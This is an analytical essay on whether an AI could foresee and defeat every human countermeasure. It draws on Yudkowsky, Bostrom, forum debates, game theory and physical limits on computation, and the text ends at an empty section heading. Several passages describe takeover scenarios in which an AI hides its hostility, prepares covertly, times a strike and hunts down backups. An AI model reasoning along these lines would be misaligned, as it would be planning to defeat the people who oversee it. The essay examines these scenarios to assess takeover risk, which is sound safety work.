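# Could an AI Compute the Best Response to Every Human Threat and Act at Once?

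## The claim and what it assumes

An AI takeover is an outcome in which an AI system gains power that humans can no longer reverse. Two separate questions bear on how likely this is: whether a capable AI system would have goals that conflict with human goals, and whether it could win if it did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes both in its definition of takeover risk, which is the risk that advanced AI is misaligned with humanity, meaning that it pursues goals people did not intend, and is also able to overpower humanity.

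People who think an AI could win a conflict with humans often imagine that it would foresee everything humans might do to stop it, work out the best reply to each move, and act before anyone could react. If this is right, there is little point in discussing off-switches, armies or security teams, because the AI will already have planned for all of them. Few writers make the whole claim outright. Readers mostly piece it together from vivid passages by several authors, who claim rather different things.

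### The terms, in an everyday case

Suppose a bus company plans to enter a city where another company already runs the routes. The newcomer is an agent in the sense that it has a goal, profitable routes, and chooses actions that advance it. An agent in this sense need not have inner experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use "wanting" in the same behavioural sense. In a passage quoted by a Lawfare reviewer, they say the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning.

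The established company can cut its fares, hire away drivers, sue, or lobby the council to refuse a licence. Each of these is a threat, meaning an action by the other side that could stop or weaken the newcomer. For an AI system, the threats are human actions such as shutting it down, cutting it off from networks, attacking it with force, or using a rival AI against it.

Planning is working out in advance which actions lead to the goal. One way to plan is by search, as when the newcomer's managers trace possible sequences (we cut fares, they match us, we add a route, they sue) and compare the outcomes. A policy is more demanding than this kind of plan because it specifies what the company does in every situation it might observe. Even with only three possible moves by the established company and four possible replies to each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 policies for a single round.

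A best response is the policy that does best against one particular policy of the opponent. The newcomer can react to what it sees, but it has to make some commitments first, and money set aside for a fare war cannot be spent on lawyers. The best split depends on how the established company will behave, so the newcomer cannot compute a best response without knowing or guessing that company's policy. The commercial counterpart of takeover would be a monopoly that neither the old company, the council, nor the courts could undo.

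### Where the claim appears

The best-known wording comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work) to kill everyone. He writes that if humanity lost a conflict with a sufficiently powerful mind, the result would be at least as lethal as a scenario in which everyone alive "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

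In the scenario behind the sentence, the AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know who the client is to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a primitive molecular-scale factory, which builds better machinery, which builds artificial bacteria that run on sunlight and air. These spread through the atmosphere, hide in human bloodstreams and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model", the least that such a system could do, because he reasons that a better mind than his would do at least as well as a plan he can think of.

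Critics dispute whether such machines are possible. Even if they are, the AI in this scenario has very few replies to work out, because humans learn of the conflict only when they lose it and never make a move beforehand. Yudkowsky's direct comment on timing in the same list is much milder. He writes only that events do not by default unfold on a timescale that makes it easy for people to react. He also grants that there are theoretical limits on how much any mind can learn from a given amount of evidence, though he thinks they are very high.

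He had already explained the single second in autumn 2021, in a written exchange between Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky. He imagined an AI that conceals its hostility while it raises its chance of success from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%. Only then does it kill everyone at once, to minimise the small remaining chance that some human responds by a route that left no trace on the internet or in anything else the AI could examine. This is close to the opposite of the strong claim, because the AI hurries in case its list of threats has gaps. It would have much less reason to hurry if the list were complete.

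Waiting also has a price in his account. Distant galaxies drift out of reach as the universe expands, and humans may switch on a competing system in the meantime. A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that a strike at time *t* succeeds and *p*′(*t*) the rate at which that chance is rising. Let *h* be the chance per day that discovery or a rival ends the attempt, and λ the fraction of reachable resources that the AI loses per day. Waiting a little longer pays as long as

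*p*′(*t*) / *p*(*t*) > *h* + λ

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* has reached 99%, *h* is one in a thousand, and λ is negligible. Further waiting can add at most one percentage point, and ten days of it would lose about that much, so the AI has nothing to gain by holding out longer. Yudkowsky is therefore describing a planner that weighs odds and accepts some chance of failure. He even allows that a young AI might misjudge the moment and copy itself onto the internet early enough for people to notice.

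The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a longer sequence in *Superintelligence* (2014), dividing a takeover into four phases. In the first, researchers build a system that can help improve its own design. In the second, the system improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. In the third, covert preparation, it makes a robust plan, hides what it can do, and gathers money, computing power and human helpers. The fourth, overt implementation, begins only when the AI is strong enough to no longer need secrecy. That phase may open with a strike as sudden as the one in *AGI Ruin*, using weapons that the AI has already spread around the world at concentrations too low to notice. The preparation for such a strike may be slow.

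Bostrom also retells an early version of Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario. He notes that because a human invented it, the strategic skill in it is only human-level, and the superhuman part is the biochemistry. He treats all such details as illustrations, since nobody can know them in advance. His general conclusion assumes that the superintelligence has no intellectual peers and that humans have not arranged effective safety measures beforehand. The strong claim assumes neither, because the AI is supposed to have an answer to safeguards and rival AIs too.

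Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to the subject of replies in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online material for their 2025 book. They ask the reader to imagine playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, a sensible amateur checks the board again instead of celebrating. They recommend the same respect for any mind substantially smarter than your own. It may see every flaw you see, and the best move it finds "may well be stronger than the very strongest move you saw".

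The claim compares two players and does not require the stronger one to be perfect. Yudkowsky calls this relation instrumental efficiency. He and Soares say that a more advanced mind is not omniscient. Their example is that visiting aliens with thousands of years more science could not state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but we could not say in which direction their estimate would be off. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* makes the related point that a weak player cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict who will win. From these fairly modest premises, Yudkowsky and Soares still conclude that humanity should expect to have no winning move against a superintelligence. The main scenario in their book unfolds in stages rather than as an instant strike. As The Argument's reviewer recounts it, the AI releases a seemingly mild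 virus that goes on to cause many rare cancers, and people then turn to the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this is only one possible path.

The strongest version of the claim appears in less guarded writing. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "perfectly calculated attack" in which the AI maps its target's processors, network connections, backups and methods of copying itself, then strikes once it is absolutely certain. The attack could take seconds. In this scenario, backups on disconnected machines would not help, because the plan covers every point from which the target could be restored and uses hacked robots, drones or unwitting people to deal with the physical ones. If some backups were hidden, the attacker would deduce where they probably are.

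The target in this scenario, however, is another AI. A. Nobody thinks humanity would be a far harder target logistically. A flawless plan would be easy to devise, but carrying it out would require vast numbers of weapons, simultaneous strikes on every continent and long monitoring for survivors, so the AI would first have to spend a long time acquiring control of infrastructure. Even against a rival AI, the essay does not meet its own standard of an attack that is over in seconds. A. Nobody concedes that no attacker could guarantee permanent destruction, and that the winner might have to suppress surviving fragments over time.

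Critics tend to describe the strong version when they set out what they reject. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, says many "doomers" expect that superintelligent AIs could perfectly predict the outcome of battles. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, write more carefully that people often assume, without saying so, that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. The second description seems to me the fairer one to apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because their hydrogen example is hard to reconcile with perfect prediction.

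### The four premises

Spelled out, the strong claim depends on four premises:

1. The AI can list every human threat.
2. It can compute the best response to each.
3. Its predictions hold long enough for it to rely on them.
4. It can act before humans respond.

People conclude that resistance is futile, because the AI would have a winning response ready for anything humans might try and would act before they tried it.

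The first premise is demanding because the list must include every threat, even measures that no one has thought of yet, such as whatever an engineer improvises when something looks wrong at a data centre. Leaving out an unimportant threat would not harm the AI, but the AI can only know that a threat is unimportant if it has considered it.

The second premise is harder to satisfy than it sounds. A best response is a response to an opponent's whole policy, not to a single action. Humans can combine threats, and replies that work against each threat separately may fail against several at once. For example, hiding copies of itself in many data centres might protect the AI from a shutdown at one of them, but it would also give investigators more places to find it. The AI therefore has to know how people would choose and combine their actions, so the second premise depends on the third.

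That premise has two parts, one about people and one about things, and someone could accept either and reject the other. In the discussion under *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, the commenter anonymousaisafety calls the part about people the "strong Psychohistory assumption". The name comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which a fictional science predicts the behaviour of large populations far into the future. On the part about things, the main post points out that Yudkowsky assumes, without saying so, that the AI designs new machinery from existing data and gets it to work without the trial and error that human inventors need.

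The fourth premise is in tension with the first two. If the AI strikes first and the strike is total, humans never reply, so the AI doesn't need a catalogue of best responses. If it does need one, humans are still acting and the conflict is lasting long enough for surprises. The scenario in *AGI Ruin* is entirely about winning by acting before the opponent can, while the comparison with Carlsen is about winning by responding better. The strong claim relies on both, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. Answering every chess move brilliantly doesn't show how fast a program could build a weapon.

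A participant in the *Contra EY* discussion similarly distinguished three arguments that people conflate. In the first, the AI makes a single attack that nobody detects. In the second, it makes many attacks that together are unbeatable. In the third, it makes many attacks that humans could beat but couldn't be confident of beating. Only the second looks much like an AI with a response to every human threat.

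### The weaker claim

The most common reply to doubts that an AI could calculate perfectly is that it does not need to. Anonymousaisafety argued that AI systems will quickly find good solutions but not optimal ones, and so will still have to experiment. Another commenter replied that an AI need not solve every hard problem: "You just need to take over the world." It could avoid plans that depend on unpredictable events, stay able to make small corrections, and prepare several alternatives. The commenter suggested that, with enough backups, an AI with a 94% success rate on individual problems could achieve a higher rate overall.

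The AI's chance of success depends on whether its plan needs only one part to work or all of them. If it has three independent routes to its goal, each with a 94% chance, and any one is enough, it fails about once in 4,600 attempts (0.06³). If its plan has ten steps that must all succeed, each with the same 94% chance, the plan works only 54% of the time. Real plans contain both structures. The routes may also not be independent, because a first attempt that fails publicly is likely to make the second harder.

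The difference between the strong and the weak claim is easiest to see in symbols. Write *W*(*π*, *σ*) for the chance that the AI wins when it follows policy *π* and humans follow policy *σ*. The strong claim is that some *π* exists, and that the AI can find it, such that

*W*(*π*, *σ*) = 1 for every *σ*

The weak claim replaces "every" with an average over what humans are actually likely to do:

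Σ *P*(*σ*) · *W*(*π*, *σ*) ≥ *q*

Here *P*(*σ*) is the probability that humans follow *σ*, and *q* is the chance of success that counts as enough. The strong claim is false if any human policy would defeat the AI. Such a policy does little to undermine the weak claim if people are unlikely to adopt it, and they might be if it means switching off most of the world's data centres because of a suspicion.

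How large *q* has to be depends on whose decision it informs. Bostrom points out that people will rarely stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, whereas an AI might lack that caution and try to take control of the world at poor odds. An AI under no time pressure could also wait for better odds, as in Yudkowsky's 2021 account. For someone deciding whether to worry, *q* can be even lower, because a modest chance of losing everything is already serious.

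Some versions of the weak claim do not require the AI to be a better strategist than people. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs of roughly human ability could win by outnumbering people. But "well enough to win" has to include what happens after the fighting. A writer for AI Impacts, commenting on the sentence about everyone falling over dead, objects that both sides can lose, so defeating people is not the same as winning. If everyone died in a society much like the present one, the AI would probably doom itself too. An AI that cares about its own future would therefore also need a plan for keeping itself running without people.

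## Optimal, better than any human, and good enough

The strong claim is that an AI would have the best response to every human threat, and the weak claim is only that its responses would be good enough. Yudkowsky's instrumental efficiency falls in between, since it requires that no human could improve on what the AI does. An AI can easily meet one of these standards without meeting another, because the best available policy can still lose and a clumsy one can win. A children's game with two coins shows most of the differences.

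### Matching pennies

Two players each hide a coin under one hand, heads or tails up, and uncover them together. If the coins match, the first player wins a point from the second. If they differ, the second wins a point from the first. Let the AI be the first player and a human the second. If the AI shows heads with probability *a* and the human with probability *p*, and the two choose independently, the AI's average gain per round is

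*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) − *a*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *a*)*p* = (2*a* − 1)(2*p* − 1)

A human who tosses a fair coin in private and shows the result has *p* = ½. The second bracket is then zero, so the AI averages zero whatever it does, even if it has read everything the human ever wrote. Against a human who shows heads 60% of the time, the AI does best by always showing heads. It wins about 60 rounds in a hundred and loses 40, an average gain of 0.2 per round.

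Always showing heads is the AI's best response to this particular human, but it would be a terrible policy against someone who noticed and switched to tails. The AI can limit the danger by showing heads less often, at the price of a smaller gain:

| AI's strategy | Human tosses a fair coin | Human shows heads 60% of the time | Human always shows tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0 | +0.2 | −1 |
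| Heads 75% of the time | 0 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The only equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to toss fair coins. If an AI plays its equilibrium strategy, an opponent who knows that strategy can't exploit it, but the AI also gains nothing from the opponent's bad habits. It can gain more only by betting that those habits will continue.

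Habits can be subtler than a preference for heads. Someone who strictly alternates shows heads half the time, but anyone who spots the pattern wins every round. If *g* is the AI's chance of guessing the human's next choice correctly, given everything it knows, its best average gain is 2*g* − 1. Better prediction therefore helps only as far as the human is predictable. Once the AI has found whatever pattern there is, more intelligence does not raise *g*. More information might, for example from a hidden camera, so the human has to toss the coin in private.

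The number of rounds matters too. With an edge of 0.2, the AI is behind after a hundred rounds only about 2% of the time, but loses any single round 40% of the time. A takeover attempt that humans would punish if it failed is closer to a single round.

Randomness gives the human only limited protection. Suppose defenders hide a backup in one of ten buildings, chosen by lot. An AI that can search one building before they react has a 10% chance of finding the backup, and one that can search nine has a 90% chance. A. Nobody's attacker deduces where hidden backups probably are, but it couldn't deduce which building was chosen by lot. If it could search all ten before the defenders reacted, it would find the backup without deducing anything.

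In the coin game, the AI's best response is to match the human's coin, but it must commit before it sees that coin, so no single choice is best against both heads and tails. The phrase "the best response to every threat" makes sense where the AI sees each threat coming and still has the time and means to answer it. Where it must commit first, its best response depends on the human policy, as the bus company's did on its rival's. That policy may in turn depend on what humans expect of the AI, because defenders who expect it to hide in data centres will look there.

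The strong claim requires one policy that wins against every human policy. Such a policy exists in some conflicts, such as the one where the AI can search all ten buildings. None exists in matching pennies, so even a more intelligent player can't find one. Therefore, however well the AI plans, whether the strong claim is true depends partly on how lopsided the conflict is.

### Optimal given what the AI knows

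An AI that does not know which human policy it faces can still have an optimal policy of its own. The usual standard is expected utility, where utility is a number that ranks outcomes by the agent's goals. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises its average utility over the environments it might be in, each weighted by its probability. With *π* for the agent's policy and *E* for an environment, including the people in it, the formula is

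*π*\* = argmax<sub>*π*</sub> Σ<sub>*E*</sub> *P*(*E*) · *U*(*π*, *E*)

"Argmax" means the policy with the largest sum. Russell and Subramanian point out that this sum is an average based on the agent's own beliefs, so perfect rationality does not require omniscience.

An optimal policy can therefore do badly even when the reasoning is sound. Suppose the AI assigns a 70% probability to its opponent showing heads 60% of the time, and a 30% probability to its opponent showing tails 60% of the time. It expects heads with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so its optimal first move is heads, for an expected gain of 0.08. If the opponent in fact prefers tails, the AI loses 0.2 per round on average until it switches to tails, which it does once it has seen three more tails than heads. A game of a hundred rounds leaves plenty of time for that, but in a conflict that humans could end in the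 first few rounds, the AI might lose without making an error.

### Strategies that no human could improve on

Yudkowsky set out his intermediate standard on Arbital, an online reference site that carried many of his articles on AI. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient, relative to you and within some domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much by its own preferences as the best strategy you can think of. Writing *V*(*π*) for the expected utility of a policy, the condition is

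*V*(*π*) ≥ *V*(*π*′) for every *π*′ that humans can think of

For an optimal agent, the same inequality holds for every *π*′ available to it, including any that no human could think of. Given the same information, an optimal agent is therefore always efficient. But an efficient agent can be far from optimal if humans are bad at thinking of strategies in the domain.

The idea is mainly useful as a check on predictions. Suppose someone says that an AI built to make paperclips will follow plan X, and you can see that plan Y would produce more paperclips. Then either the AI won't follow X or you have misjudged one of the plans. This doesn't mean it will follow Y, because it may have found something better than both. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* likens such an AI to a time machine that always outputs whatever leads to the most paperclips, but warns that the comparison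 is a poor guide to how much the AI can do. An efficient AI can still fail, just as a perfect player loses a game that can't be won.

The companion idea for beliefs is epistemic efficiency, which an agent has if humans cannot predict the direction of its errors, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of aliens estimating the amount of hydrogen in the Sun. Arbital compares this with share prices. Markets are often wrong, but someone who claims a reliable way to predict 10% monthly moves in large American companies is almost certainly mistaken. The same article acknowledges that the comparison does not extend to strategy. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market that would design a nuclear plant at least as good as any a human could propose beforehand.

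The article also says that instrumentally efficient agents are "unknown outside of very limited domains". There are precedents in a few games, but efficiency across the whole real world is a prediction about future systems.

The private coin is a problem for the definition. Once the coin has landed, the human knows which side the AI should show and the AI doesn't, so the human can think of a better move than the AI can. Arbital's account avoids this by requiring that an efficient agent can always learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any human's. That requirement is hard to meet when people keep secrets. An engineer who has told nobody about a plan to cut the power knows something the AI may have no way to learn, and in Yudkowsky's own 2021 account, the AI hurries because of plans that left no trace.

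One commenter on the article tries to prove that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The commenter argues that it would not knowingly keep a bias and that, by definition, it is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. It would therefore already have predicted and removed any error that humans could predict. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. That premise is false in the case of the private coin, where the human has the relevant fact. The commenter also assumes that removing an error takes no time.

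Another commenter, whose name is missing from the surviving copies of the page, objects that the threshold hardly matters for safety. The commenter argues that efficiency means being smarter than people in every way, while discussions of AI risk usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter also holds that crossing the threshold doesn't change the nature of the safety problem or of AI's economic value. Superintelligence in this sense would be enough to produce many interesting phenomena, in the commenter's view, but almost none of them require it.

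The reply beneath the comment defends efficiency as a plausible result of enough cognitive power, and as a quick answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something obviously foolish. It also concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". That seems the right way to settle the dispute. An AI that falls short of efficiency might still be dangerous, so showing that a system makes visible mistakes does not show that it is safe. For the same reason, people who assume efficiency when they argue for catastrophe are assuming more than they need to, and more than anyone has observed.

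In a 2015 exchange with Yudkowsky about AI goals, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much it would matter if an AI with human values were slightly less efficient than its rivals, in the looser sense of being less productive. Christiano (2015) imagined two projects racing to take over the world, with productivity varying at random by a factor of about two. A project with a 5% disadvantage would still win about 48% of the time. He called a loss of that kind "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He also warned that people often guess an approach to be 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%, and a gap of that size would decide the race.

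### Moves that are not on the list

Each round of matching pennies offers only two moves, heads and tails, but nobody has a complete list of moves for the real world. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

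Even a tic-tac-toe program could be dangerous if it could act outside the game, although people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly too. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the program could turn its circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The analysis of the board would still be correct, but it would not cover these actions. The same objection applies to any proof that an AI cannot win at matching pennies, because the AI might find a way to see the coin.

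In what he calls strong uncontainability, the agent wins by using facts that we don't know. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of running river water through it. But they would not have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they did not know how pressure and heat are related.

These examples are a good reason to distrust any list of what a superintelligence could do, but they are weaker support for the premise that the AI could list everything humans might do. Yudkowsky himself allows that an agent less competent than a human may still be uncontainable, because it searches a part of a rich domain that humans find hard to handle. By the same reasoning, people might surprise an AI that is better than they are at almost everything.

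### The cost of thinking

If someone cuts an AI's power before it finishes computing the perfect response, that response is no use to it. The expected-utility formula doesn't account for this delay, because it compares policies as if the agent could pick the best one instantly. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. They contrast perfect rationality with a program that eventually finds the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. In chess, such a program might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and run out of time before making its move.

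The economist Herbert Simon proposed that real decision-makers often satisfice. Russell and Subramanian describe his satisficing designs as deliberating until they reach a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level". In the notation above, the agent stops at the first policy it finds with *V*(*π*) ≥ *q*. The weak claim about takeover has this form, with *q* as the chance of success that the AI will settle for. Such a sufficient strategy may not be efficient, since a human might easily see how to improve it. Even the best idea that anyone can think of may fall short of *q*, so an efficient strategy may not be sufficient.

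Satisficing leaves open how high the agent should set its sights. An obvious answer is to have it first work out how much thinking each decision deserves, but that calculation takes time as well, and can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian propose to judge whole programs instead. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that performs best, on average, of all those its machine can run. Where *l* is a program, *M* the machine and *L*<sub>*M*</sub> the set of programs that *M* can run,

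*l*\* = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ *L*<sub>*M*</sub></sub> *V*(*l*, *M*)

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup> different programs. A small fraction of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament conditions. So the standard can always be met in principle, even if nobody knows which program meets it.

Under time pressure, a program that gives rougher answers sooner often does better than one that gives the best answers. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three decision procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and yields an action worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best answer it has. Running all three in order has an expected value of 0.25. On the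 same figures, running only the third is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the deadline usually comes first, and running only the second is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An AI that expects humans to discover it at an unknown time faces the same kind of choice, and may do better with a rougher plan that it can finish sooner.

Limits on computation can also change which strategies form an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If players with unlimited computing power repeat the game for a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray each other in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by the game theorist Abraham Neyman showing that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists when the players' memory is small relative to the number of rounds.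 Results about players with unlimited computing power may therefore not hold for real players, whether human or artificial.

The best-known attempt to define a single ideal agent for every environment is AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) builds it by combining the expected-utility rule with Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. As observations come in, AIXI discards the programs that do not fit them and takes the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. In the abstract, Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but says its major drawback is that no computer can run it.

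The obstacle is more than a shortage of processors. Some uncomputable quantities are at least limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep printing guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when they have settled. Hutter still described AIXI in this way in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Three years later, *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proved that AIXI as usually defined is not even limit-computable. The same paper showed that a nearly optimal version is, where "nearly optimal" means that its expected reward falls short of the best possible by no more than some small chosen amount *ε*:

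*V*(*π*) ≥ *V*(*π*\*) − *ε*

Giving up a tiny amount of reward thus yields an agent that a computation can approach in the limit, which is impossible for the optimal agent. This is still far from a practical design, because a real agent has to act before the computation's guesses settle. Hutter also constructed a version with explicit limits on time and program length, and showed that it is more intelligent, by his measure, than any other agent within the same limits.

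AIXI also has no correct model of an equal rival. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which builds on AIXI to define an agent that is part of its own environment, notes that AIXI reasons only about computable things and is not computable itself, so it never considers a world that contains another AIXI. This matters in a conflict because a rival AI is one of the threats that, under the strong claim, the AI can answer.

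None of this limits how dangerous a real system could be, since an AI could outperform people without being AIXI. But it does mean that making an AI smarter won't necessarily end in an optimal one.

### Tic-tac-toe, a chess engine and a firm

In tic-tac-toe, a program can meet all the standards. A computer can easily work out an equilibrium strategy that never loses, and no human can improve on that guarantee. The strategy never wins against someone who knows the game, so whether it is good enough depends on whether the goal was to win or to avoid losing. To do better against weak players, the program needs to know something about them. If it opens in a corner, seven of the eight replies lose to perfect play, and only the centre saves the game. If it opens in the centre, four of the eight replies lose. The corner therefore works better against someone who replies at random, but it gains nothing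 from the first reply of someone who knows to take the centre. Both openings are equally good in equilibrium, so only facts about the opponent can give the program a reason to prefer one.

Nobody has shown that any chess engine plays optimally, because chess has too many possible continuations for anyone to have solved it. Engines are still more than good enough to beat people. Whether they are instrumentally efficient depends on who is checking. Arbital says that an ordinary player should treat a modern engine as efficient, but makes an exception for an international grandmaster with hours to think. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, goes further and says that the argument holds for machine chess "without amendment", even against the smartest human looking with the naked eye. Arbital similarly limits its claim to people without machine assistance. Someone with a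 second engine may well find a mistake in the first one's play, and humans in a conflict with an AI would have machines too.

It is easy to credit a program with efficiency too soon, as Yudkowsky did in the same 2016 essay. AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google DeepMind, had won two games against the champion Lee Sedol when he wrote that human professionals who thought they had spotted its errors were failing to understand it. AlphaGo then played some strange moves and lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added notes conceding that this partly invalidated what he had written, and that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs". Most of its odd-looking moves were too clever for people to follow and a few were mistakes, but observers could not tell which were which until the result was known.

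Firms are not efficient. Arbital notes that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive or abandons a policy that outsiders had long known to be a mistake. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that firms excel only at work that many people can share. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers, but a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 would have played little better than its strongest player and could not have beaten the world champion.

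Yet inefficient firms often drive rivals out of business. The bus company described earlier could overpay its drivers, run half its routes badly, and still have enough money to outlast its competitor in a fare war. Arbital attributes the limits on corporate power partly to outside checks, such as other firms, governments and public opinion, and partly to the people inside, who can refuse orders or fear prosecution. An AI working through copies of itself might face only the outside checks, and could then gain more power than a firm with the same faults in its strategy.

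## Whether every threat could be listed and solved in advance

In a small enough game, a computer can work out the best reply to everything the opponent might do. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three coins from a pile, and whoever takes the last coin wins. A player who faces one, two or three coins takes them all. A player who faces four must leave between one and three, and so loses. A player who faces five, six or seven can therefore win by leaving four, and a player who faces eight loses because every move leaves five, six or seven.

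Game theorists call this backward induction, because it starts from the end of the game. Let *V*(*s*) be the result of position *s* for the player about to move, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If *s*′ stands for any position that this player can move to, then

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*s*′</sub> [−*V*(*s*′)]

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for one player is bad for the other. Once the computer has worked back to the starting position, it has an answer to every sequence of moves. The first two premises of the strong claim, that an AI could list every human threat and compute the best response to each, together mean that it could do the same for a conflict with humanity.

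How much work this takes depends on what the computer keeps track of. A game that starts with 21 coins can go 223,317 ways, but the pile can have only 22 sizes. A program that follows each line of play separately will solve the same small piles thousands of times. If it records its results, it solves each pile only once. The gap between the number of games and the number of positions is even wider in Go, where players place black and white stones and capture those they surround. For a board of two points by two, *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) counts 57 legal positions and 386,356,909,593 possible games.

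### Chess, Go and the limits of physics

A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from on each turn, and a game lasts about 80 turns, counting both players. That gives 35<sup>80</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>123</sup>, lines of play.

There are far fewer positions, because many sequences of moves lead to the same one. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021) credits Chinchalkar with a 1996 proof that at most 1.78 × 10<sup>46</sup> positions are legal. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025), posted on a forum for chess programmers, gives a lower figure based on random sampling. Tromp numbered the positions in a set of 8.7 × 10<sup>45</sup> that is certain to contain all the legal ones, then drew two million at random. For each, he and his helpers looked for either a game that reaches the position or a proof that no game can. Roughly one in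 eighteen was legal, which puts the total near 4.8 × 10<sup>44</sup>. Tromp and Farnebäck give an exact count for Go on the full board, which is about 2.08 × 10<sup>170</sup>.

Whether numbers like these are too large depends on how fast a computer could ever be. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derives a maximum speed from quantum mechanics. A computer with energy *E* can perform at most

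2*E* / *πħ*

basic logical operations per second, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant. If a one-kilogram computer could put all its mass to use as energy (*E* = *mc*²), the limit would be about 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. Splitting the work among parallel processors doesn't raise the total, because they have to share the same energy.

At that speed, with a single operation for each position or line, the times come out as follows.

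| Game | Legal positions | Lines of play | Time to visit every position | Time to follow every line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>40</sup> | under a billionth of a second | under a billionth of a second |
| Othello | 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>58</sup> | under a billionth of a second | 7 months |
| Chess | 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 10<sup>123</sup> | a millionth of a second | 6 × 10<sup>64</sup> years |
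| Go | 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> | 10<sup>505</sup> | 10<sup>112</sup> years | 10<sup>447</sup> years |

A real program needs many operations for each position, but even with 10,000 per position, this machine would solve chess in about a hundredth of a second. The 10<sup>123</sup> lines of play in chess therefore don't make it physically unsolvable, because the computer can work through positions instead, and there are few enough of those.

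The same change isn't enough to solve Go. *Computational capacity of the universe* applies these physical limits to all the matter in the universe. By a common estimate, the observable universe contains about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms of ordinary matter. If all of it had computed at the maximum speed since the Big Bang, it would have completed about 10<sup>121</sup> operations. The number of Go positions is about 10<sup>49</sup> times larger.

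Even for chess, storage is a problem as well as speed. Lloyd calculates that the one-kilogram machine could store about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, but a table listing a win, draw or loss for every chess position needs nearly 8 × 10<sup>44</sup>. At one bit per atom, the table would have about a thousandth of the Moon's mass. The machine is also far beyond any known engineering. Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and clearing away its errors would take about as much power as the Sun puts out. For ordinary matter, the estimate drops to 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second, which would take about 13 hours to go through the chess positions at one operation each. Limits of this kind can show that some computations will never happen, but they are not evidence that anyone, or any AI, will get near the limits.

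### What people have solved, and what it cost

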